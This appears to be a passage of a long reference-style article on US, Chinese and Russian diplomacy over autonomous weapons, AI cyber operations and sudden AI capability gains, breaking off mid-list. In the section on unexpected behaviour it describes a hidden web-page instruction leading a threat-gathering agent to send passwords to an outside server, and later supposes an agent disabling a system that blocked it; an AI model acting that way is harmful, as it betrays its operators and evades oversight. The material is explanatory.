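# Autonomous weapons, AI cyber capabilities and sudden capability gains in great-power AI talks

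## The three concerns and the kinds of agreement governments discuss

Diplomats have discussed limits on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014, when members of a UN weapons convention took up machines that choose their own targets. The great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) are competing in military AI, yet the same three dangers come up whenever their officials discuss restraint: weapons that select and attack targets on their own, AI that carries out cyberattacks, and AI progress that takes governments by surprise. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in May, September and November 2026. Officials often call the possible results of such talks "guardrails", a term that covers anything from a telephone line to a treaty.

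Russia takes part in the UN talks, where decisions need consensus, but most of the diplomacy is between Washington and Beijing because the two countries have the most advanced AI. Experts in both countries share this view. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the United States and China the "two major AI powers". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which makes recommendations to the US Congress, calls China "the only other current AI superpower".

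### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, long before today's AI, and it arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

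Militaries usually classify weapons by the role a person plays in using them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the standard terms. With a human "in the loop", an operator chooses the target and the weapon attacks it, as when a guided missile steers itself to a ship that an officer has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Defences against missile salvos often work this way because a crew cannot approve each shot in time. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation, although a commander still decided to send the weapon.

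The same hardware can fall on either side of these lines. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described operators making the final decision on each attack. A definition therefore has to specify whether it applies to what a weapon can do or to how it is used.

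Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in September 2026. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS had been working from its draft *Rolling text* (2025), which covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The definition applied even if an operator had set the parameters of the target, and even if the system's use killed nobody. In a United Nations session shortly before the group finished, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. On that reading, the Altius would seem to count, whatever its operators do in practice. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*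 (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the agreed text.

American policy leans the other way. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the special review for autonomous weapons if its makers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Both approaches are also hard to apply to groups of targets. An officer who selects a particular formation of tanks has chosen the targets, but a drone ordered to attack any tank it finds chooses them itself. In an intermediate case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that hunt them down one by one are still carrying out the officer's choice.

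Another difficulty is that the target may be chosen outside the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. The rules could then cover software that sifts sensor data and nominates targets, even if a person fires an ordinary missile at the end.

All three great powers say they favour human control, broadly the requirement that people make or can override decisions to use force, but they mean different things by it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require manual control of the weapon, and that a commander's informed decision about when, where and how to use it can be enough. A US Senate committee approved a bill in 2026 that would define the phrase more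 precisely. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists supervision by operators, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected targets among the bill's requirements. Russia's delegate told a September 2026 meeting preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged Washington and Beijing to adopt a shared definition so that they cannot use identical words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

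### Cyber operations, capability jumps and unexpected behaviour

An AI-enabled cyber operation is an intrusion into computer systems, or the theft or disruption of what they hold, in which AI does a substantial part of the work. What counts as "substantial" is open to argument, but when a criminal asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, a person still runs the operation. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, contrast this sort of help with "agentic" systems, in which a language model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a code interpreter, acts, checks the result and decides on the next step. Such an agent can chain dozens of actions without human input, and one operator can run hundreds or thousands of agents at once. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) grades these tools on a scale adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level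 5 (full autonomy). One open-source system is intended to reach Level 4, where several specialised agents do the work and a person supervises their choices.

US Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over autonomous weapons, but it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its requirement does not apply to an AI agent breaking into a foreign network.

The third concern, surprise, can mean that AI progress departs from its trend or that it outpaces governments' plans, and the two are better kept apart. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than governments had planned for, so even steady progress can count. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' skill at cyber tasks is not a sudden leap. In early 2025, researchers extrapolated from scores of roughly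 60 percent on a software engineering test to a predicted 87 percent in early 2026, and they were largely right. The argument is fair as a description of the technology, but a defence ministry that made its plans without looking at the trend could still be surprised.

Unexpected behaviour is an AI system acting in ways its developer or operator did not intend, and it requires no new capability. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a company's agent that gathers reports on cyber threats from emails and the open web. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to collect passwords and send them to an outside server, the agent may comply, treating the instruction as one more step in its task. A model that finds software flaws far faster than last year's, and does exactly as its operators ask, would be a capability jump without unexpected behaviour. Governments want early notice and testing to guard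 against capability jumps. If a system behaves unexpectedly, they may need to convince a rival that nobody ordered it to.

### From a government's own rules to a verified treaty

The instruments on offer can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest, starting with unilateral policy. The usual example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking any other country. Contrary to many news reports, the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

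The next step up is a political statement, a shared position without legal force. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that the statement covers only the decision itself, not AI in the command and communications systems around it. AI software could filter the warnings that reach a president without contradicting the statement.

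A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. The idea comes from the Cold War. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* floats an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" as one example for AI. It also puts on this rung the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which might as easily sit with the political statements, so the boundary is not sharp. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 clearly belongs here. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that it would not restrain either country's AI development and has no provision for enforcement. (American texts speak of "super intelligence", or SI, incidents. That has been the Trump administration's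 official name for AI since September 2026, and in those texts it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

The strongest kind of agreement is a verified treaty, which sets binding limits and gives states a way to check that others comply. A treaty can also bind states without inspections, and the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons has focused on getting any binding rules at all. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for negotiations in 2027 and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ThePrint reported that, as of March 2026, Russia and the United States were among the states opposed to new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient.

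### Why rivals might want common limits

Competing governments can still share an interest in avoiding certain outcomes, such as accidental escalation, in which machines respond to machines before any person has decided anything. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) noted that some of the most dangerous false alarms of the Cold War ended harmlessly because of human judgment, and warned that shipboard defence systems do not necessarily pause for human judgment. Jiang describes an equivalent risk in cyberspace, where one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

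In other cases a person does decide, but on bad information and in a hurry. Suppose the network a navy uses to send orders to its ships starts to fail. Technicians find an AI agent moving from machine to machine and trace its instructions to servers in a rival country. The agent may be heading for the links that carry nuclear orders, and the defence minister has ten minutes to decide how to respond.

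Several explanations fit these facts. The rival's leaders may have ordered an attack. One of their intelligence services may have told an agent to copy documents, and the agent disabled a system that blocked it. Somebody may have hijacked a legitimate agent with planted instructions. A criminal group may have rented those servers because of their location. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that agents often show no outward sign of who they work for, and that machine-generated false signals can mislead investigators, so ten minutes of forensics may not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

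Time pressure lowers how sure the minister needs to be before retaliating, even though the evidence is no better. Let p be the probability that the rival government ordered the attack, L the harm from waiting if it did, and W the harm from retaliating if it did not. Retaliation looks better than waiting only when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p is greater than W / (W + L). If a mistaken retaliation would be nine times as bad as a mistaken wait, the minister should be more than 90 percent sure before acting. But if waiting might leave the country unable to respond at all, L grows. Once L equals W, the minister need only be more than 50 percent sure.

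If the other government calls to say that the operation was unauthorised and its engineers are shutting it down, that should lower p, the probability that the attack was deliberate. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the call helps if something backs it up, such as technical details that let the defenders stop the agent or a record of honest warnings. Somebody also has to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and expects that agreeing on a response in Beijing could take days.

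The remaining shared interest concerns people who answer to neither government. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose developer has released its trained parameters. A working technique for getting round a model's safety training can spread as easily. The Red Cross fears that armed groups will acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people. Brookings' essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026) argues for US-Chinese coordination against these risks, including shared safety guidelines and crisis channels. It is less certain how far the skill to misuse AI has already spread. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the barriers for criminals and militants may fall over time, but caution that a highly capable state-linked group carried out the best-known AI-run intrusion, disclosed in 2025.

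### Why they hold back

A government that accepts a limit has to worry that its rival will cheat, and the Altius suggests why AI makes this worse. If a drone can already do everything alone, the operator's approval depends only on settings and standing orders. A military could change these overnight, and nobody outside can see them. Distrust of the rival's motives adds to the problem. According to the CNAS commentary, retired Chinese military leaders said they regarded the Pentagon's "responsible AI" principles as a bad-faith way of avoiding multilateral limits on autonomous weapons.

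The other fear is that an agreement would lock in a disadvantage. A limit agreed today tends to fix the two sides roughly where they stand, which puts off whoever is behind, and whoever is ahead would give up the chance to extend a lead. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and the call in China's current five-year plan to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Beijing also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Russia sees large advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions in advance. American officials have said for years that they may have to build such weapons if competitors do, and preparations for fighting with unmanned systems have continued alongside the diplomacy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,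 reported that on 30 November 2026 Pentagon officials set a timetable for a new command that is to unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027.

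## Talks on weapons, cyber operations and AI before 2025

Until 2023, disarmament delegates in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons, cyber specialists separately worked out rules for hacking, and no official forum dealt with sudden gains in AI capability. Diplomats began to bring these subjects together only when the United States and China started talks on AI itself.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN, 2013 to 2024

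The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to halt work on "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalls pressing member states to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. Sixteen countries in the disarmament committee supported discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2013 the convention's members agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014.

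The CCW was an attractive forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen explain in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* that it is an umbrella treaty from 1981 to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 members used it to ban blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. All three great powers belong to the CCW, but its consensus rule lets any one of them block a text.

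Many states attended from the start. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 87 at the 2014 meeting and 94 at the 2016 meeting. In December 2016 the members replaced these informal meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and met for two separate weeks in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

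In 2017, the experts disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. France and Italy thought autonomous weapons did not yet exist, whereas Egypt thought some existing systems might count. Britain's definition required a system to understand "a high level of intent". No weapon of the time could do this, so a ban using that definition would have covered no existing weapons. Norway's working definition was a system that searches for, identifies and attacks targets, and a ban using it might have covered weapons already in service.

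In April 2018 China told the group that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign then added it to a list of 26 states in favour of a ban, which included neither the United States nor Russia. But the Chinese delegation stressed that the ban would apply only to use, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Under such a ban, China could still have developed and stockpiled the weapons. The day China told the group this, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

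A Chinese position paper from a few days earlier made the offer smaller still. As the version of the CNAS article in Lawfare points out, the paper did not call for a ban, and it described autonomous weapons very narrowly. *China's position on autonomous weapons* gives the five features that China considered essential:

- The weapon carries a payload large enough to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
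- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities.

A weapon must meet all of these conditions to fit the definition. The Harpy drone is lethal and finds its own targets, but it attacks only radar emitters and does not learn. A drone that hunts tanks by itself also falls outside the definition if its operator has an abort button, even when events move too fast for anyone to use it. The definition covers roughly a machine that kills at random, cannot be switched off and develops beyond its design. The laws of war already prohibit attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and it is hard to think of a commander who would want such a weapon.

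In China's defence, a ban on the worst imaginable weapons might attract states that would refuse a wider one. Its delegates moved some way towards this argument in a 2022 paper submitted to the expert group (United Nations (2022)). The paper uses almost the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguishes from acceptable ones that stay under human control. Under this distinction, a weapon with a stop button can at least count as autonomous, but the ban would be no wider.

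In 2018, Russia and the United States opposed opening any treaty negotiations. Without a definition or a mandate to negotiate, the group settled for eleven principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also review the legality of new weapons and guard them against hacking and against theft by terrorists. The principles do not oblige states to give up any weapon or specify how much control a person must have, or when, so all three great powers could accept them without changing their plans.

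Support for binding rules grew, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority could not adopt them. The 2021 review conference ended without agreement to negotiate. In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group until 2026 to draft elements of an "instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding. This postponed the main dispute to the 2026 review conference. In December 2023 supporters went to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, and 152 states backed a resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons but created no rules. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained.

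### Cyber agreements from 2013 and 2015

Cyber diplomacy produced commitments sooner. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about computer attacks, so that either could ask the other about a suspected attack before retaliating. Their cyber emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software. The nuclear risk reduction centres, which the two countries had used since the 1980s to notify each other of missile launches, would also carry urgent questions about cyber incidents. A direct voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official on Russia's Security Council.

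The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning through the nuclear centres about interference in the coming presidential election. The equipment worked, and the Russians reportedly gave a noncommittal reply. But the channel was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and it was of little use here because Washington already believed that the Russian government was responsible.

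In July 2015, two years after the hotline, a different UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Its members came from 20 countries, including all three great powers. Under these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support operations that damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. They should not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory, and they should not interfere with the emergency teams that repair networks. Before blaming anyone for an incident, they should consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution.

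In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. That same month hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The next expert group's talks failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. Governments reaffirmed the norms in 2021, so states can still cite them when they complain about each other, but the norms provide no way to settle whether a complaint is true.

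Obama and Xi announced a narrower agreement in September 2015. Each government agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its own companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage, so it would not have covered the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had discovered earlier that year and linked to China.

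It is disputed whether China kept its promise in the first two years, but much less so for the years after that. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But it dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, and in May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking companies. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the first weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it. Some of the apparent drop may also be due to better concealment, as hacking work moved from the army to the more skilful Ministry of State Security.

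By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies and the firms that managed their computer systems, and said the men had worked with the security ministry. China denied the accusations. Most plausibly, American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the theft for a time, and the agreement mostly confirmed a change already under way.

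Part of the trouble was that the prohibition, as worded, depended on the thief's purpose. An investigator can trace an intrusion to a ministry without learning what the ministry did with the files, and plans for a jet engine are useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer. A rule against breaking into private companies for any reason would have been easier to check, but it would also have applied to American intelligence agencies.

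The episode influenced later AI diplomacy. Washington came to believe that its cyber agreement with Beijing had put American companies at a disadvantage, according to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

### How AI became a subject between Washington and Beijing

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference that covered much more than autonomous weapons. Lonergan quotes its warning about "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", the escalation of conflicts and damage to the global strategic balance. China urged the major countries to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner" and not to seek absolute military advantage, and asked for weapons to remain under human control.

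*Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded that Beijing's paper on military AI was meant to present China as a responsible international player. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* objected that the paper had nothing on restricting machines that choose and fire on targets. Both points are fair. Even so, the paper treated military AI as a danger to relations between nuclear powers, and Washington and Beijing later agreed on some shared wording about that danger.

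The American counterpart was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. States that endorse it pledge to review the legality of AI weapons, test them throughout their service, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and none of it is legally binding. By May 2024 about 53 countries had endorsed it, but China had not, as Breaking Defense reported in *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Russia had not endorsed it either.

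The stated Chinese and American positions overlap a good deal, since both favour human responsibility, testing and respect for existing law. They differ on who should write the rules. China wants the UN to be the main forum, while the declaration was an American text that other countries could choose whether to endorse. China's plea against "absolute military advantage" amounts to asking the United States not to use its lead.

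In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a narrower proposal for a global accord that AI could never authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* describes the proposal as part of a renewed effort to draw China into nuclear negotiations. That link gave Beijing a reason to be wary, because China had far fewer warheads than the United States and had long refused to discuss limits on them.

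Biden and Xi discussed AI in person on 15 November 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California. Press reports beforehand had suggested that they might pledge to keep AI out of armed drones and nuclear command. They agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the White House summary, the talks were meant to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. China's Foreign Ministry, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed government talks on AI among areas for "dialogue and cooperation", alongside a working group on narcotics. It gave much more space to Xi's complaint that American export controls were stifling China's technological progress.

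The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. This difference mattered later, because Washington thought it had arranged to discuss the dangers of AI, while Beijing had agreed to discuss AI in general, and American limits on the sale of advanced chips were an obvious topic. The Biden administration had imposed sweeping limits in October 2022 and tightened them a month before Woodside.

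Scientists meanwhile got further than the officials. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II dialogue, meaning that the participants did not speak for their governments. Among those who signed the resulting statement were Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

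- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- taking actions to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

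The line on weapons concerns chemical, biological and nuclear arms, so a drone that picks its own targets would not cross it. The line on cyberattacks is close to what governments were arguing about two years later, and the one on self-improvement concerns a possible source of sudden capability gains. Most of the lines concern what a system *can* do, so checking them would require testing AI models before release. The researchers asked for such tests and for governments to require registration of the most capable models, but their statement did not bind anyone in power.

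### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI on 14 May 2024. Roughly nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). In the same week, experts from the two countries met unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described that meeting as a deeper exchange.

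Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that administers export controls. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the other Chinese delegates as officials from the country's science, industry and planning ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed officials from its defence ministry.

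The Americans wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI. Officials told reporters beforehand that they were not seeking a joint statement and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", Breaking Defense reported. Asked whether the two countries might agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear arsenals, the officials said only that they expected to discuss the full range of risks.

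China's motives are harder to document. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing saw international discussions as a way to gain insight and influence, even if the United States did not want to cooperate on developing AI. Zhao added that China wanted to look like a responsible power with a leading role in global governance. China also wanted relief from the chip controls, but Washington had ruled that out before the talks began.

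Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, for its 2026 story, that the American delegation had high hopes but was soon disappointed. They said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan, who had helped arrange the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He also thought that China's leaders accepted the need for cooperation in principle but saw it as a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

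The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs, is less dramatic. It says the two sides had an "in-depth" and "constructive" discussion of AI's risks and governance. China called for the UN to lead on global rules and offered to work with other countries, including the United States, towards a widely accepted framework. It also took a stern position on American "restrictions and pressure". The English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), gives this phrase as "restrictions and repression". The White House disclosed that the Americans had complained about China's misuse of AI, which the Chinese summary doesn't mention. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press article, reports both governments' complaints.

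These versions are compatible, because a meeting can be constructive for a side that says what it came to say. The participants' account needs some caution, since they gave it two years later and the only one the newspaper names, Daniel Remler, had led AI policy at the State Department. Talk of high hopes also does not fit well with the briefing before the meeting, in which American officials had seemed to be trying hard to lower expectations.

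Several analysts have since blamed the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call the meeting a mismatch, and advise both countries to send senior officials and technical experts together in future.

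This is probably true to some extent, but the attendance lists only partly support it. The Chinese delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, and both of the American leaders were policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military applications, which would be odd with no defence ministry listed on either side. A Chinese team with a few more engineers and fewer diplomats would still have had instructions from a government that considered the chip controls the main problem, and the Americans would still have had instructions not to discuss them.

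Sullivan believes that the Chinese officials largely did think runaway AI was really far-fetched. Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI in factories and services, and American fears about the most advanced systems seemed less relevant to them. Remler doubts that China was so uninterested, since its technologists follow American AI closely. The IDAIS statement supports Remler to some extent, because prominent Chinese scientists had signed a warning about self-improving AI in Beijing two months earlier. But the scientists' concern does not establish what the ministries' policy was. An official might have taken the danger seriously in private and still seen no reason to say so to a government that was withholding chips.

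The Geneva talks produced no agreement. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that they had no significant results, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024) warned that talks on AI could not be separated from the rest of the relationship. The two governments co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN that year, but those dealt with civilian uses such as development. No second round of talks took place before Biden left office.

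### The Lima statement of November 2024

At REAIM, an international summit on military AI held in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action", according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*. China and about 30 other countries did not endorse it. The blueprint included a commitment on nuclear weapons, similar to language American diplomats had been promoting for two years.

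On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese version, reported in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds "instead of AI". The leaders also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase from China's 2021 paper.

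The Lima statement covers little compared with the Seoul text. The Seoul wording, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Seoul blueprint | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Warnings and analysis behind the decision | Human control, where critical | Nothing |
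| Carrying out the order | Human control, where critical | Nothing |
| AI in conventional weapons | Deserves policy attention | General call for prudence |
| AI in cyber operations | Deserves policy attention | Nothing |
| Checking compliance | Nothing | Nothing |

The gaps could matter in a crisis. The Lima wording allows an AI system to filter the warnings that reach a president, rank targets for retaliation and recommend when to fire, because a human has still decided as long as the president gives the order. It is also unclear how the wording applies to standing orders. If a leader orders the military in advance to launch whenever a computer reports certain signs of attack, one could argue that either the leader or the computer made the decision.

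Later descriptions have tended to overstate the Lima statement. According to the Los Angeles Times story, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would include communications and warning systems that the statement does not cover. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan described a policy under which the decision to use nuclear weapons "would never be handed over to an AI", but the leaders had affirmed the need for human control, which is weaker than promising a policy.

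Even the Lima agreement took about a year to negotiate, which seems strange at first. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) notes that a month before the Lima meeting, an American security memorandum had already prohibited using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures. When asked in Lima about the danger, Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

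Sullivan later attributed the delay to China's distrust of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so a Chinese deal with Washington would expose a difference between China and Russia. Official nuclear talks between the United States and China had resumed briefly in November 2023 but stalled again before the Lima meeting, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'*. Beijing's difficulty, then, was in reaching any agreement with the United States about nuclear weapons.

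Agreement was possible because the commitment was narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Lima as a parallel declaration, in which each country announced a restraint it had its own reasons to keep. By their account, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's. Leaders of nuclear powers have little to gain from giving up a decision as important as whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, has an obvious interest in keeping it.

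A pledge of this kind does not need inspectors, because a country that would keep the rule anyway loses little if its rival cheats. Neither country had to give up chips, warheads or a lead in AI. Extending the pledge to early warning would have been harder, since both militaries may want software that reads sensor data faster than people can, and each would have had to open some of its most secret systems to prove compliance. Extending it to autonomous drones would have been harder still, because both countries were building them.

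This may also be why China accepted in Lima what it had declined in Seoul, although Sullivan would not speak for Beijing when a reporter asked about the change. The Lima wording was narrower, and it came from two presidents acting as equals rather than from a conference where the United States had many allies. Sullivan called the statement a place to start and distinguished it from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

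In Lima, Biden separately raised "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure, the kind of target the 2015 UN norms were supposed to protect. The White House readout does not connect this complaint to AI and records no agreement on it.

Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would carry the AI agreement forward when reporters asked him about it in Lima. During the transition he urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue with Beijing, but found that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

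## How autonomous weapons came into use, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the mass use of small drones as weapons, and radio jamming gave both armies a reason to let drones finish their attacks without an operator. In February 2025 Ukraine began organising its best drone units to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, in which drones would eliminate all enemy activity, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. Army Technology cites a Ukrainian government figure of about 820,000 reported drone engagements. As far as anyone can tell, people still chose most of the targets, but machines had taken over much of the work before and after that choice.

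### One attack, step by step

Most of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. On its account, an attack on a Russian tank would go roughly like this:

1. Detection: a reconnaissance drone sends video to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield data system. Software finds about 70 percent of the enemy equipment in the video and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each piece.
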